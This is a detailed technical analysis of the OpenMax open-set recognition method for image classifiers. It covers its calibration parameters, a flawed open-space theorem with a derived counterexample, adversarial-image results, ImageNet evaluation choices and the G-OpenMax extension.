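Standard training does not fix the zero point of the logits. The usual loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, so adding the same constant to every logit does not change the loss. *The Z-loss* also points out that the gradients of this loss with respect to the logits sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the last layer's biases, and the level of the logits depends partly on the initial values of those biases.

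The problem may have been mild for AlexNet. Bendale and Boult described the logits of classes beyond the tenth rank as very small, which suggests that the leading logits were mostly positive. They also chose α and ε on the same network they tested, so the values suited its zero point. Another network with equally good softmax probabilities could need different values or have leading logits too close to zero for the method to work.

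Adding a constant to all logits also affects the calibration when the distance combines Euclidean and cosine distance, as in Bendale and Boult's main experiments. Subtracting 8 from all logits leaves the Euclidean distance between the raccoon and the dog mean at 10.4 but raises the cosine distance from 0.16 to 0.56. The distances of the training dogs also change, so F may rise or fall.

### What α controls

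A larger α lets more classes contribute to the unknown activation, but it also increases the rank weight of every class that OpenMax already revises. For example, the fifth-ranked class has a rank weight of 0.5 when α is 10 and 0.75 when α is 20.

At α = 1, OpenMax leaves every logit unchanged, however far the image is from the class mean, because the only class eligible for revision has a rank weight of (1 − 1) / 1 = 0. The unknown class still enters the softmax with a logit of 0, which lowers the probability of "dog" in the worked example only from 0.952 to 0.951. "Unknown" can be the most probable class only if every known logit is negative.

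At α = 2, the top class has a rank weight of 1/2 and the second class has 0. The revised logits of the top class and the unknown class are:

v̂₁ = v₁ × (1 − F₁ / 2)

v̂₀ = v₁ × F₁ / 2

F₁ is below 1 at any finite distance, so the top class keeps more than half of its logit and the unknown class gets less than half. If v₁ is positive, the unknown class therefore cannot have the highest probability, and OpenMax can reject the image only by using the threshold ε. In the far case of the worked example, "dog" would keep 4.4, "cat" would keep its full 5, and "unknown" would get 3.6. OpenMax would classify the photograph as a cat with a probability of 0.55, even though F for "cat" is 0.95.

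When α is 3 or more, the activation moved from the top class can be enough on its own to give the unknown class a higher activation than the top class has left. This happens when v₁ is positive and F₁ exceeds α / (2(α − 1)).

| α | Rank weight of the top class | Sum of all rank weights | F₁ needed for "unknown" to overtake the top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 | never |
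| 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.53 |

With α = 10, the required F₁ of 0.56 lies a little past the middle of the tail. Activation from the lower-ranked classes lowers the required F₁.

That extra activation can cause errors, because the unknown class sums contributions from several classes while each known class has only its own logit. Suppose a photograph lies so close to the dog mean that F₁ is 0. The dog logit is 15, the next nine logits are 5 each, and the other 990 are 0. Softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.999. If the photograph is far from the means of the other nine classes, so that F is 1 for each, the unknown class receives (0.8 + 0.7 + … + 0.1 + 0) × 5 = 18. OpenMax then gives "unknown" a probability of 0.95 and rejects the photograph, even though it shows a typical dog.

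This did not happen to the real baseball, which kept its probability of 0.94. But an image that matches its top class perfectly can still be rejected when several other classes also have fairly high logits. A larger tail size increases this risk, because F then rises earlier for those classes too.

Bendale and Boult found that α = 10 worked best on ImageNet, as measured by F-measure, which combines precision and recall. Lower values of α reduced the F-measure, and higher values barely improved it. They thought this was probably because the logits of lower-ranked classes are too small to matter. That explains why including more classes has little effect, but a larger α also increases the rank weights of the classes already included, which the explanation doesn't address.

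### How the order of the classes can change

Softmax ranks classes in the order of their logits. OpenMax can change this order, because each class loses a different share of its logit. In the far case of the worked example, "dog" falls from 8 to 3.20 and "cat" from 5 to 3.42, so "cat" becomes the most likely known class. OpenMax still rejects the photograph, because "unknown" has a probability of 0.911. With α = 2, however, the same change of order led OpenMax to answer "cat".

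Bendale and Boult noted that OpenMax often changes the ranking of the classes. When the leading class loses part of its logit, the probability of a lower-ranked class can rise. This can correct a mistake by the network or introduce a new one. In one of their examples, softmax classified an ImageNet validation photograph correctly, but OpenMax misclassified it after reducing the probability of the right class.

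Unlike most methods that add rejection to a trained network, OpenMax can change which known class is predicted. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenMax with four such methods, including softmax and maximum-logit thresholds. The other four predict the class with the highest logit and use their scores only to decide whether to reject. They therefore have identical accuracy on known classes when nothing is rejected, while OpenMax's accuracy can differ.

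The rank weights can completely reverse the order of the top classes. If F is 1 for all of the top ten classes and α is 10, the first class keeps a tenth of its logit, the second keeps two tenths, and the tenth keeps all of it. With ten equal positive logits, the class that started in tenth place would end up first among the known classes. "Unknown" would usually have the highest probability, but the order still matters for a list of the five most likely classes. Bendale and Boult suggested that OpenMax could provide such a list with an option to reject, but they did not test it.

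### Why OpenMax still needs ε

The threshold ε catches inputs for which no class has a high enough probability. Some of these inputs lie close to a class mean, such as unknown species that resemble known ones. Bendale and Boult also mentioned objects so small in the photograph that the network responds weakly, although the pattern of logits still roughly fits a known class.

Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* that a low probability for "unknown" does not guarantee a high probability for any known class. For example, suppose the blurred photograph with the logits 9, 9 and 4 lies close enough to both the dog and cat means for F to be 0 for each. OpenMax then moves no activation, and the unknown class has a logit of 0. The probability of "unknown" is below 0.0001, but "dog" and "cat" have only 0.498 each, so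 the photograph is rejected if ε is 0.6.

Bisgin and colleagues also note that a high probability for "unknown" forces the known probabilities down, because all the probabilities must sum to 1. They conclude that the unknown probability adds no new information, and evaluate methods using only the probabilities of the known classes. For OpenMax's own decision rule, this is right when ε is above 0.5. If "unknown" has the highest probability, no known class can have a probability above 0.5, so the threshold alone would reject the same inputs. Below 0.5, checking whether "unknown" ranks first and applying the threshold can give different answers. In the conference version, Bendale and Boult plotted their main results for thresholds from 0 to 0.45, all within this range.

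In one example from the paper, AlexNet labelled an adversarial image of a hammerhead shark "scuba diver" with a probability of 0.32. A threshold of 0.3 on the softmax probability would have accepted this wrong label. OpenMax rejected the image because it gave "unknown" a probability of 0.49, the highest of any class. When Bendale and Boult blurred the image slightly and ran it through the network again, OpenMax labelled it "hammerhead" with a probability of 0.79. They suggested that rejected images could be reprocessed in this way, or labelled by people so that the classifier could learn new classes.

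OpenMax can accept an input that softmax rejects at the same threshold, although Bendale and Boult stated that OpenMax rejects more inputs if they have even a small chance of being unknown. In the near case of the worked example, "unknown" has a probability of 0.002, but the probability of "dog" is 0.952 under softmax and 0.986 under OpenMax. With a threshold of 0.97, softmax would reject the photograph and OpenMax would accept it. The same value of ε can therefore be stricter for one method than for the other, so a fair comparison requires choosing the threshold separately for each.

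Bendale and Boult proposed choosing ε, α and the tail size with a grid search, which tries many combinations and keeps the one with the highest F-measure. The search uses training images and, unlike the construction of the unknown class, also needs a sample of images from unknown classes. They left fooling images out of the threshold selection and described the aim as setting the method's overall sensitivity. An ε that works well on one set of unknown images may reject too many or too few inputs on another.

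## What the open-space theorem does and does not guarantee

Bendale and Boult also gave a theoretical argument for OpenMax that does not depend on any sample of unknown images. Theorem 1 of the OpenMax paper states that a deep network with OpenMax in place of softmax "provides an open set recognition function". With the right threshold, such a function keeps open space risk below any chosen limit. Bendale and Boult claim this only for distances between activation vectors, and their proof uses the older idea of compact abating probability.

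### Compact abating probability

Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, defined a compact abating probability (CAP) model as one in which the probability of class membership decreases, or abates, as a point moves from known data toward open space. Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, restate the formal condition. A function A is abating if every point v has some training example v* for which:

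0 < A(v) ≤ Ψ(d(v, v*))

Here d is a distance, and Ψ is a continuous, nonnegative, decreasing function whose square has a finite integral. The integral can be finite only if Ψ shrinks to zero, so A must also shrink to zero far from the data. "Compact" refers to a cutoff beyond which the model sets the probability to exactly zero, so the accepted region is bounded.

For example, in the Weibull fit for dogs from the calibration section, 1 − F(d) is 1 near the dog mean and falls toward zero with distance. A classifier that accepts an input as a dog only if 1 − F(d) is at least 0.1 rejects every input more than 9.9 units from the mean. It therefore rejects the raccoon, at 10.4, but also the farthest training dog, at 10.

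Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, built a classifier that works this way. For an input at distance d from a training example, it computes the probability that the two belong together as exp(−(d/λ)^κ), the same quantity without a shift. It fits this curve to half the distance from the training example to each of the nearest examples of other classes. It then picks the class with the highest probability and rejects the input if that probability is below a threshold. The decision uses no logits, so the accepted region is a finite collection of balls around training examples.

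A Weibull fit alone does not bound the region. According to *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021), the PI-SVM, which calibrates support vector machine scores with extreme value theory, does not always bound open space. The W-SVM bounds it with a separate one-class model, not with its Weibull fits.

### The proof and what it borrows

Bendale and Boult's proof has four steps:

1. F increases with the distance from the class mean, so 1 − ω decreases with it.
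2. The functions 1 − ω therefore form the basis of a CAP model.
3. OpenMax applies a "weighted monotonic transformation" to F, so two theorems from the 2015 conference paper on open-world recognition apply.
4. A threshold on the probability of the unknown class therefore manages open space risk in the space of activation vectors.

In that open-world paper, Bendale and Boult first proved a result about weighted sums of CAP models for one class:

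M(v) = c₁M₁(v) + c₂M₂(v) + … + c_kM_k(v), with every c between 0 and 1

For any limit on open space risk, even zero, some threshold keeps M within that limit. The proof cuts off each model so that it accepts only a bounded region containing no open space. A finite union of such regions is also bounded and contains no open space. The paper that proves the theorem remarks that the proof extends to monotonic transformations "with appropriate choice of thresholds". OpenMax needs this extension, but the paper does not write it out.

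Their other theorem is that a classifier that manages open space risk after a linear transformation of the features also manages it in the original space. The bound can be loose when the transformation discards dimensions, because a small risk in the transformed space may correspond to a risk in the original space that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions discarded.

Both theorems establish only that a suitable threshold exists. A classifier that rejects every input labels no open space as a known class, and Bendale and Boult acknowledged that the zero-risk threshold may leave a classifier with little or no ability to generalise.

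### Where the proof fails

The claim about 1 − ω holds only for the misprinted weight. The corrected ω decreases with distance, but it cannot replace 1 − ω in the proof, because an abating function must approach zero and ω does not. With α = 10, the weight of the top class never falls below 0.1, and the weight of the tenth class stays at 1. The quantity 1 − F does approach zero, but OpenMax does not threshold it.

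OpenMax also doesn't form the kind of sum that the open-world theorem covers. Its unknown activation is:

v̂₀ = 0.9 F₁v₁ + 0.8 F₂v₂ + … + 0.1 F₉v₉

The theorem requires fixed, non-negative coefficients, but the coefficients in OpenMax include the logits v₁ to v₉, which change with every input and can be negative.

Softmax adds a further difficulty. Bendale and Boult themselves pointed out that, in a classifier based on class means, softmax gives the nearest class a probability near 1 for points far from all the means, so their theorem does not cover softmax. They also warned that the theorems are "not a license" to claim that any algorithm with a reject option manages open space risk. OpenMax includes an unknown class in the softmax, which can prevent the problem, but only if the unknown activation outgrows the known logits far from the data.

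Jang and Kim argue more broadly that most deep methods use extreme-value calibration without a theoretical foundation, because nobody has shown that the network's scores rise and fall with distance from a class's examples. They prove that their own network has zero open space risk, but they had to redefine open space so that a point counts as open only if its score is lower than those of the training examples by some margin. Under this definition, a point far from the data with a high score is not open.

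### A counterexample

The following counterexample is derived from the corrected algorithm and is not a published result. It uses a classifier with 1,000 classes, α set to 10, and the logits −t, −2t, −3t and so on down to −1,000t. As t grows, this activation vector moves away from every class mean without limit, so F approaches 1 for every class.

With F at 1, the revised logits are:

- top class: 0.1 × (−t) = −0.1t
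- second class: 0.2 × (−2t) = −0.4t
- third class: 0.3 × (−3t) = −0.9t
- unknown class: −(0.9 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + … + 0.1 × 9)t = −16.5t

All the other revised logits are lower than the third class's. The top class leads the second by 0.3t and the unknown class by 16.4t. The table uses F = 1 because the vector is already more than 18,000 units long at t = 1.

| t | Length of the activation vector | Softmax: top class | OpenMax: top class | OpenMax: unknown |
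|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,271 | 0.632 | 0.393 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 91,356 | 0.993 | 0.805 | below 10⁻³⁵ |
| 10 | 182,711 | 1.000 | 0.952 | below 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 20 | 365,422 | 1.000 | 0.998 | below 10⁻¹⁴⁰ |

As an activation vector grows along certain directions, the top class's probability approaches 1 under both softmax and OpenMax, although OpenMax's is lower. No threshold ε below 1 on that probability rejects all of these vectors, and neither does any fixed positive threshold on the unknown probability. Small changes in direction give the same result, so OpenMax accepts an unbounded cone of vectors. Open space risk measured inside a ball therefore approaches 1 as the ball grows.

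### Why the signs of the logits matter

The theorem's conclusion largely holds if the leading logits are positive, as a defender could argue they usually are in trained networks. Suppose the ten highest logits are all at least zero and the highest is positive. Once F is close enough to 1 for these classes, the top class keeps about a tenth of its logit and the unknown class receives at least about nine tenths of it. Contributions from the lower-ranked classes also keep the unknown class's score above those of the other known classes, so OpenMax rejects the input. This is also a derivation, and it bounds the accepted region for such inputs.

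One positive logit is not enough, however. If the top logit is t and all the others are −t, then far from the means the top class's activation falls to 0.1t, while the unknown activation is 0.9t − 3.6t = −2.7t. OpenMax accepts such an input with a probability that approaches 1 as t grows. Building an image to raise one score and lower the rest moves its logits toward this pattern. OpenMax did reject the fooling images shown earlier, so their other leading logits were probably not this low.

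Training does not fix the zero point of the logits, so whether the leading logits are positive can differ between networks and has to be tested. The test would need inputs far from the training data, because high logits on ordinary photographs of known classes are weak evidence about the logits on such inputs. Bendale and Boult report no such test.

The counterexample refutes the general theorem, but only measurements can show whether real images reach the region where OpenMax fails. Pixel values are limited, so a network's logits are bounded, and this might keep real images out of that region. Bendale and Boult considered the same defence for softmax and rejected it, because fooling images make softmax fail within the range a real network can reach.

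Support vector machines have a similar condition. With an RBF kernel, each training example's contribution to the score fades with distance, so the score approaches a constant, the bias, far from the data. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Open-Set Support Vector Machines*, studied when such a machine has bounded open space risk. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* gives the condition as a negative bias, which makes the machine reject distant inputs. OpenMax has no comparable constraint on the level of its logits.

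### Near a class mean but unlike the class

Even a correct proof would cover only activation vectors. Bendale and Boult had a good reason to measure distance between these vectors, because the changes in an adversarial image are too small to detect by pixel distance. But a network maps many different images to similar logits, so an image unlike any training photograph can produce logits close to a class mean. The theorem on linear transformations can at best extend the guarantee back through the last layer to the deep features. It cannot extend it to the pixels, because most of the network is not linear.

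The problem occurs in a mild form when an unknown class resembles a known one. In one example from the supplement, OpenMax labelled a subway train, an unknown class, as a streetcar with probability 0.64, compared with 0.52 from softmax.

The problem is more severe with adversarial images, and Bendale and Boult conceded that OpenMax fails to reject those whose target class is similar to the original class. They left adversarial images out of their experiments because the result would depend on which pairs of classes they chose. They expected OpenMax to reject most adversarial images if the pairs were chosen at random, since most pairs of classes are dissimilar.

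### Adversarial images aimed at OpenMax

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) later tested this in *Adversarial Robustness* by comparing softmax and OpenMax on GoogLeNet, which is deeper than AlexNet but was trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. They started with 12 images: eight photographs that both versions classified correctly, two patterned fooling images and two images of random noise. Before any changes, softmax assigned known classes to the four unrecognisable images, while OpenMax labelled all four "unknown".

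For each image, they tried to make the network report every other known class in turn, making about 12,000 attempts in each of four conditions. They altered the image in small steps to move its logits toward a target, and counted a success if the desired class ranked first within 500 steps. One kind of target was an exaggerated pattern, with a high logit for the desired class and very negative logits for all the others. The other was the mean activation vector of the desired class, the point from which OpenMax measures distance.

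The table gives the range of success rates over the 12 images, with the average in brackets.

| Target | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated pattern | 99.0–100% (99.8%) | 64.5–91.0% (79.9%) |
| Class mean | 95.0–100% (98.3%) | 94.7–100% (98.3%) |

OpenMax blocked about a fifth of the attempts that used the exaggerated pattern, but almost none that used the class mean. The alterations to the photographs were barely visible, with average similarity scores from 0.988 to 0.998 on a scale where 1 means identical.

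Rozsa and colleagues also compared the similarity scores statistically, counting each failed attempt as 0. Softmax and OpenMax differed clearly for the exaggerated pattern (p < 0.00001) but not for the class mean (p = 0.741). The thousands of attempts came from only 12 images and were not independent, so the p-values are less reliable than they look. The success rates are more convincing, because OpenMax did worse against class means than against the exaggerated pattern for all 12 images.

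Most of the target classes had little in common with the original image, so the weakness extends well beyond similar classes. Bendale and Boult's expectation may still hold for images made to fool softmax without regard to OpenMax. Rozsa and colleagues attacked OpenMax directly, using its stored means. They conjectured that an attacker without those means could get similar results by averaging the activation vectors of several correctly classified images.

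The exaggerated pattern has the same form as the earlier example with one positive logit. Under the corrected algorithm, OpenMax would accept an image whose logits matched it closely enough. The failed attempts therefore probably came from images that had moved only part of the way toward it, far enough from the class mean to raise F but with other leading logits still positive.

These success rates apply to OpenMax without the uncertainty threshold ε, since Rozsa and colleagues took whichever class had the highest probability. In one example, OpenMax recognised a stingray with probability 0.92, then labelled the altered photograph "goldfish" with probability 0.29. An ε of 0.3 would have rejected the altered photograph. But the attack stopped as soon as the target class became the most probable, so the experiment does not show how much protection ε would give against an attacker who kept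 altering the image.

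## The original ImageNet experiment and its reported gains

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images. They reported that it classified 3,450 more of them correctly than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than the plain network, which never rejects anything.

### The network and the test images

Bendale and Boult used BVLC AlexNet, a pretrained copy of AlexNet distributed with Caffe. Its top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which it ranks the correct class first, is about 57.1% on ImageNet's validation set. According to BAIR/BVLC, which released the network, this figure uses only the central crop of each image, and averaging ten crops should raise it slightly. Bendale and Boult averaged ten crops, so their network's accuracy was probably slightly above 57.1%.

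| Test images | Number | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from the 1,000 known classes | 50,000 | Name the class |
| Photographs from 360 dropped ImageNet classes | 15,000 | Reject |
| Fooling images, 15 for each known class | 15,000 | Reject |

The known photographs are ImageNet's 2012 validation set, which Bendale and Boult used because the labels of the official test set are not public.

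The 360 dropped classes appeared in the 2010 edition of ImageNet's annual competition but not in the 2012 edition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a history of the competition, explains the changes. In 2011, the organisers added a task that required programs to locate objects, and they changed 321 classes, removing some that are hard to locate, such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012, they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds. Only 639 classes stayed in every edition from 2010 to 2014.

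A class dropped from the list may still overlap with the classes that remain. *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment* (2020) describes a stricter check. A classifier trained on the 2012 classes labelled images from the 2010 classes, and any 2010 class with more than 10% of its images assigned to a single 2012 class was flagged. A person then judged whether the two classes were the same. Only 166 classes passed, compared with the 360 that earlier work had claimed. If all 166 belong to the 360, and each of the 360 supplied equally many images, then about 8,100 of the 15,000 "unknown" photographs came from classes that fail this check.

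If a photograph in the unknown set actually shows a known class, the network is marked wrong for labeling it correctly. *COSTARR* (2025) warns that such overlap can compromise an evaluation, and cites a finding that another common set of unknown images overlaps ImageNet's 1,000 classes by more than 40%. In this experiment, overlap would lower the scores of both softmax and OpenMax, but its effect on the gap between them is unclear.

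The fooling images came from Nguyen and colleagues. They made some with their evolutionary algorithm and others with gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the probability of a chosen class. They used a Caffe AlexNet with an accuracy of 57.4%, so it may have been a different trained copy from the one Bendale and Boult tested.

A difference between the copies of the network could matter, because fooling images are much less effective on a network other than the one they were made for. Nguyen and colleagues compared two AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights. On average, 64.4% of the patterned images made for one network received the same top label from the other, but only 6.1% received more than 99% confidence from both. If the copies did differ, a softmax threshold would have rejected more of the fooling images than their confidence on the original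 network suggests.

### How Bendale and Boult chose the settings

The experiment used a tail size η of 20 and revised the top α = 10 classes. In the main paper, Bendale and Boult say they tuned on non-test data and found the tail size on a small held-out set, repeating the process several times.

The supplement, however, suggests that Bendale and Boult may have chosen the tail size of 20 using the test images. They plot the F-measure for several tail sizes, "using validation, fooling and open set images for testing", and give the drop beyond 20 as their reason for choosing 20. The main test used the same three kinds of image. They may have chosen 20 on held-out data and then seen the same peak on the test images, but that is not how they describe it in the supplement.

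They changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | Values plotted | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Tail size η | 10, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50 | Larger tails reject more unknown images, but the F-measure falls beyond 20 |
| Revised classes α | 5, 10 | 10 is better, and higher values add almost nothing |
| Distance | Cosine, Euclidean, combined | Similar results, with combined distance slightly ahead |

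OpenMax outperformed softmax at every tail size η and with every distance measure tested, so a favorable choice of η cannot explain its whole advantage. The sweeps do not show whether the best α depends on η, although both settings affect how much activation OpenMax moves to the unknown class.

Bendale and Boult proposed a grid search to set the uncertainty threshold ε, but their headline comparison in 2016 uses the "optimal threshold" for softmax from a plot of test results. This gave softmax the same advantage as OpenMax. In a 2024 paper, Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, including Boult, criticise tuning thresholds on the test set, because a deployed system has to fix its threshold in advance. They propose choosing it on validation data with known images and a stand-in set of unknown ones.

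### What the reported gains amount to

The 3,450 images are 4.3% of the test set, and the 9,847 images are 12.3%. Bendale and Boult do not give the totals behind these differences, but they can be estimated from the network's accuracy. The plain network labels 57.1% of the 50,000 known photographs correctly, or about 28,550, and accepts all 30,000 unknown images. Adding the reported gains gives the other two rows.

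| Method | Correct responses (estimated) | Share of 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 28,550 | 36% |
| Softmax with its best threshold | 34,950 | 44% |
| OpenMax | 38,400 | 48% |

By this estimate, OpenMax responded correctly to slightly less than half of the test images. Each percentage point of accuracy gained from the ten crops would add 500 images to every row.

OpenMax correctly handled 9,847 more images than the plain network. A threshold on softmax alone accounts for about 6,400 of them, or 65%. The class means, Weibull fits and unknown class added the remaining 35%.

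Accuracy is a poor measure for this test because a program that rejected every image would be right on 30,000 of them, or 37.5%, and would score higher than the plain network. Bendale and Boult therefore preferred the F-measure, which does not directly reward rejecting unknown images.

### How the F-measure counts errors

The standard formula for the F-measure is:

F = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Bendale and Boult define the three counts as follows:

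- True positives (TP) are known images that receive the correct label.
- False positives (FP) are "incorrect classifications on the validation set", which means known images that receive a wrong label.
- False negatives (FN) are fooling images and other unknown images that the system accepts as known.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are used unusually here, since accepting an unknown image as a dog would normally be a false positive for "dog". Swapping the two terms changes precision and recall but not F, because the formula for F adds FP and FN.

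A more serious problem is that the definition doesn't make clear how to count a known image that the system rejects. The rejection could count as an incorrect classification, which would make it a false positive. It could also fall outside all three counts and lower F only by removing a true positive.

Take a test with 100 known images and 60 unknown ones, the same proportions as in the experiment, and a classifier with two possible thresholds:

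| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Known images with the correct label | 54 | 46 |
| Known images with a wrong label | 36 | 18 |
| Known images rejected | 10 | 36 |
| Unknown images accepted | 40 | 30 |
| F if rejected known images do not count | 0.587 | 0.657 |
| F if rejected known images count as errors | 0.557 | 0.523 |

For the higher threshold, the first version of F is 92 / (92 + 18 + 30) = 0.657. The second version counts the 36 rejected images as errors too, which gives 92 / (92 + 54 + 30) = 0.523. Whether the higher threshold scores better than the lower one depends on which version is used.

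Whether rejected known images count as errors affects which settings look best, and leaving them out may favour OpenMax. Bendale and Boult observed that OpenMax often rejects known images that the network has misclassified, especially photographs with several objects. Each of these rejections removes an error and raises F if rejected known images are not counted, but only replaces one error with another if they are.

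### Checking the F-measure against the image counts

Bendale and Boult report an F-measure of 0.595 for OpenMax. A 1-vs-set machine, the open-set support vector machine from 2013, scored 0.407 when they trained it on AlexNet's logits.

The 1-vs-set machine was a weak baseline, scoring well below the plain network. Because the plain network rejects nothing, its F-measure is 0.526 under both readings, based on 28,550 true positives, 21,450 wrong labels and 30,000 accepted unknown images. In the earlier version of the paper, Bendale and Boult put the comparison with the 1-vs-set machine in the supplement and called it tangential.

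The reported F-measure and image counts allow a rough test of the two readings, if both refer to the same threshold. If rejected known images count as errors, an F-measure of 0.595 with 38,400 correct responses would require OpenMax to label about 30,600 known images correctly, or 61% of them. That is probably more than the plain network labels correctly, even though OpenMax rejects some known images that the plain network gets right.

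The other reading fits both published figures more easily. For example, OpenMax could have labelled 25,000 known images correctly and 17,400 wrongly, and rejected the other 7,600 along with 13,400 of the 30,000 unknown images. Many other combinations also match.

Another possible explanation for the mismatch is that the counts of 3,450 and 9,847 are relative gains in F-measure converted into images, not tallies of individual decisions. If the ten crops raised the network's accuracy to 57.7%, its F-measure would be 0.530, and OpenMax's 0.595 would be 12.3% higher, the same percentage that Bendale and Boult give for the improvement over the plain network. The paper does not include the tallies needed to check this.

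Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, criticise the F-measure for open-set tests and cite Bendale and Boult as users of it. Some of their objections concern a version with a separate threshold for each class, which Bendale and Boult do not describe using. But two of them apply here, namely that papers often report only the best value over thresholds on the test set, and that the measure treats accepting an unknown image as no worse than confusing two known classes.

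Palechor and colleagues recommend the open-set classification rate (OSCR), which measures known and unknown images separately. For each threshold, it plots the share of all known images that receive the correct label with a probability above the threshold against the share of unknown images whose highest known-class probability is above it. In the example, moving from the lower threshold to the higher one reduces the first share from 54% to 46% and the second from 67% to 50%. A rejected known image always lowers the first share, which removes the ambiguity.

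### How much of the gain may come from fooling images

Half of the unknown images in the test were fooling images. In the supplement, Bendale and Boult write that "fooling rejection is much stronger than open set rejection", because many of the dropped classes are closely related to known ones.

OpenMax's lead of 3,450 images over softmax equals 23% of the 15,000 fooling images. Rejecting that many more fooling images than softmax would explain the whole gain, even if OpenMax did no better on the other images. Bendale and Boult plotted separate rejection curves for fooling images and for photographs from dropped classes, and reported that OpenMax did better than softmax on these plots. They did not print the numbers behind the curves, and the headline figures combine both kinds of image with images from known classes.

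The total also doesn't show how much accuracy OpenMax lost on known images, an effect Bendale and Boult call "modest". Suppose OpenMax rejected 12,000 fooling images and 3,000 photographs from dropped classes. If it still finished only 9,847 images ahead of the plain network, it would have to have got about 5,150 known images wrong that the plain network had labelled correctly, or 18% of them. With fewer rejections, the loss would be smaller.

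Which test images are most relevant depends on the application. A security system might face images built to deceive it. A wildlife camera mostly photographs real animals that its classifier was not trained on, so the 15,000 photographs from dropped classes are the relevant part of the test for that use.

### One network and one set of unknowns

Chance in the selection of images is unlikely to explain the lead. Treating the images as independent, a lead of 3,450 would be about 12 standard errors even if exactly one of OpenMax and softmax had been correct on each of the 80,000 images. The calculation does not measure how the lead would change with a different network, a different group of unknown classes or fooling images from another source.

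Bendale and Boult tested one trained network and reported no repeated runs of the main comparison. An AlexNet trained from different starting weights would have had different logits, possibly with a different zero point, and so different class means and Weibull fits. Testing several networks would have shown how much the gain varies. Later benchmarks provide some of this evidence by comparing OpenMax with simple thresholds on other networks.

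### Photographs that OpenMax got wrong

The supplement by Bendale and Boult shows three failures:

| Photograph | Status | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subway train | Unknown | Streetcar, 0.52 | Streetcar, 0.64 |
| Police van | Known | Police van, 0.65 | Ambulance, 0.45 |
| Gyromitra, a mushroom | Known | Gyromitra, 0.9991 | Unknown |

Bendale and Boult regarded mistakes like the subway train as unavoidable, but OpenMax gave the wrong answer a higher probability than softmax did. With a threshold of 0.6 for both methods, OpenMax would have accepted the train image, which softmax would have rejected.

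For the police van image, OpenMax reordered the known classes and replaced a correct label with a wrong one. With a threshold of 0.5, OpenMax would have rejected the image instead of mislabeling it, while softmax would still have labeled it correctly.

The mushroom photograph is the clearest example of OpenMax wrongly rejecting an image from a known class. A softmax threshold would have to be above 0.9991 to reject this photograph, and would then also reject many other correctly labelled images. Bendale and Boult do not give the photograph's distance from the gyromitra mean. It may have been an unusual picture far from that mean, or OpenMax may have moved enough activation from several lower-ranked classes to the unknown class to outweigh a good match.

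## Generative OpenMax: training on synthetic unknown examples

OpenMax builds its unknown class without any examples of unknown images. In *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017), Zongyuan Ge, Sergey Demyanov, Zetao Chen and Rahil Garnavi proposed generating such examples and training the network on them, a method they called G-OpenMax.

### From mixed class codes to an extra class

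The examples come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic images for them to be classified as real. In the conditional GAN that Ge and colleagues used, both networks also receive a code for the class. If the classes are dog, cat and horse, the code for "dog" is (1, 0, 0) and the code for "cat" is (0, 1, 0).

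G-OpenMax has seven steps:

1. Train a classifier on the K known classes.
2. Train a conditional GAN on the same images.
3. Give the generator mixed codes whose entries add up to 1, such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).
4. Treat the class with the largest entry, here "dog", as the correct label of the resulting image. Keep the image only if the classifier from step 1 gives it a different label.
5. Train a new classifier on K + 1 classes, with the kept images as class K + 1.
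6. Compute a mean activation vector and a Weibull fit for all K + 1 classes, including the synthetic one.
7. At test time, reduce the top α logits as in OpenMax, apply softmax and use the same rejection rule.

The published pseudocode for step 7 repeats OpenMax's reversed weight.

Ge and colleagues mixed the class codes given to a conditional generator because mixing the pixels of images doesn't produce new classes. The average of two bird photographs looks like a double exposure rather than a third species. The generator receives the class separately from properties such as the slant of a digit, so changing the class code could change the whole shape and still give a clean image.

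The selection rule in step 4 is crude. If the code (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) produces a perfect picture of a cat, the classifier labels it "cat" instead of "dog", and the picture becomes a training example for the unknown class. The rule also discards a picture of a strange animal if the classifier labels it "dog".

### A learned score for the unknown class

OpenMax gives the unknown class the activation it removes from the known classes. In G-OpenMax, the retrained network computes a logit for the unknown class directly from the image, and the activation removed from the known classes is discarded.

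The far case of the earlier worked example shows the difference. The photograph had logits of 8, 5 and 1 for dog, cat and horse, and lay far from the dog and cat means. We assume that retraining leaves these logits and distances unchanged, set α to 3, and use the corrected weight.

| Method | Unknown activation | Dog | Cat | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 6.38, the sum of removed activation | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.911 |
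| G-OpenMax, if the network responds to the image as unknown | 4 | 0.218 | 0.271 | 0.486 |
| G-OpenMax, if it does not | 0 | 0.418 | 0.519 | 0.017 |

In the last row, the photograph is as far from the dog mean as before, but G-OpenMax labels it a cat unless ε is above 0.519. Distance can lower the known logits but not raise the unknown one, so G-OpenMax depends more than OpenMax on whether its training examples resemble the unknown images it is later given.

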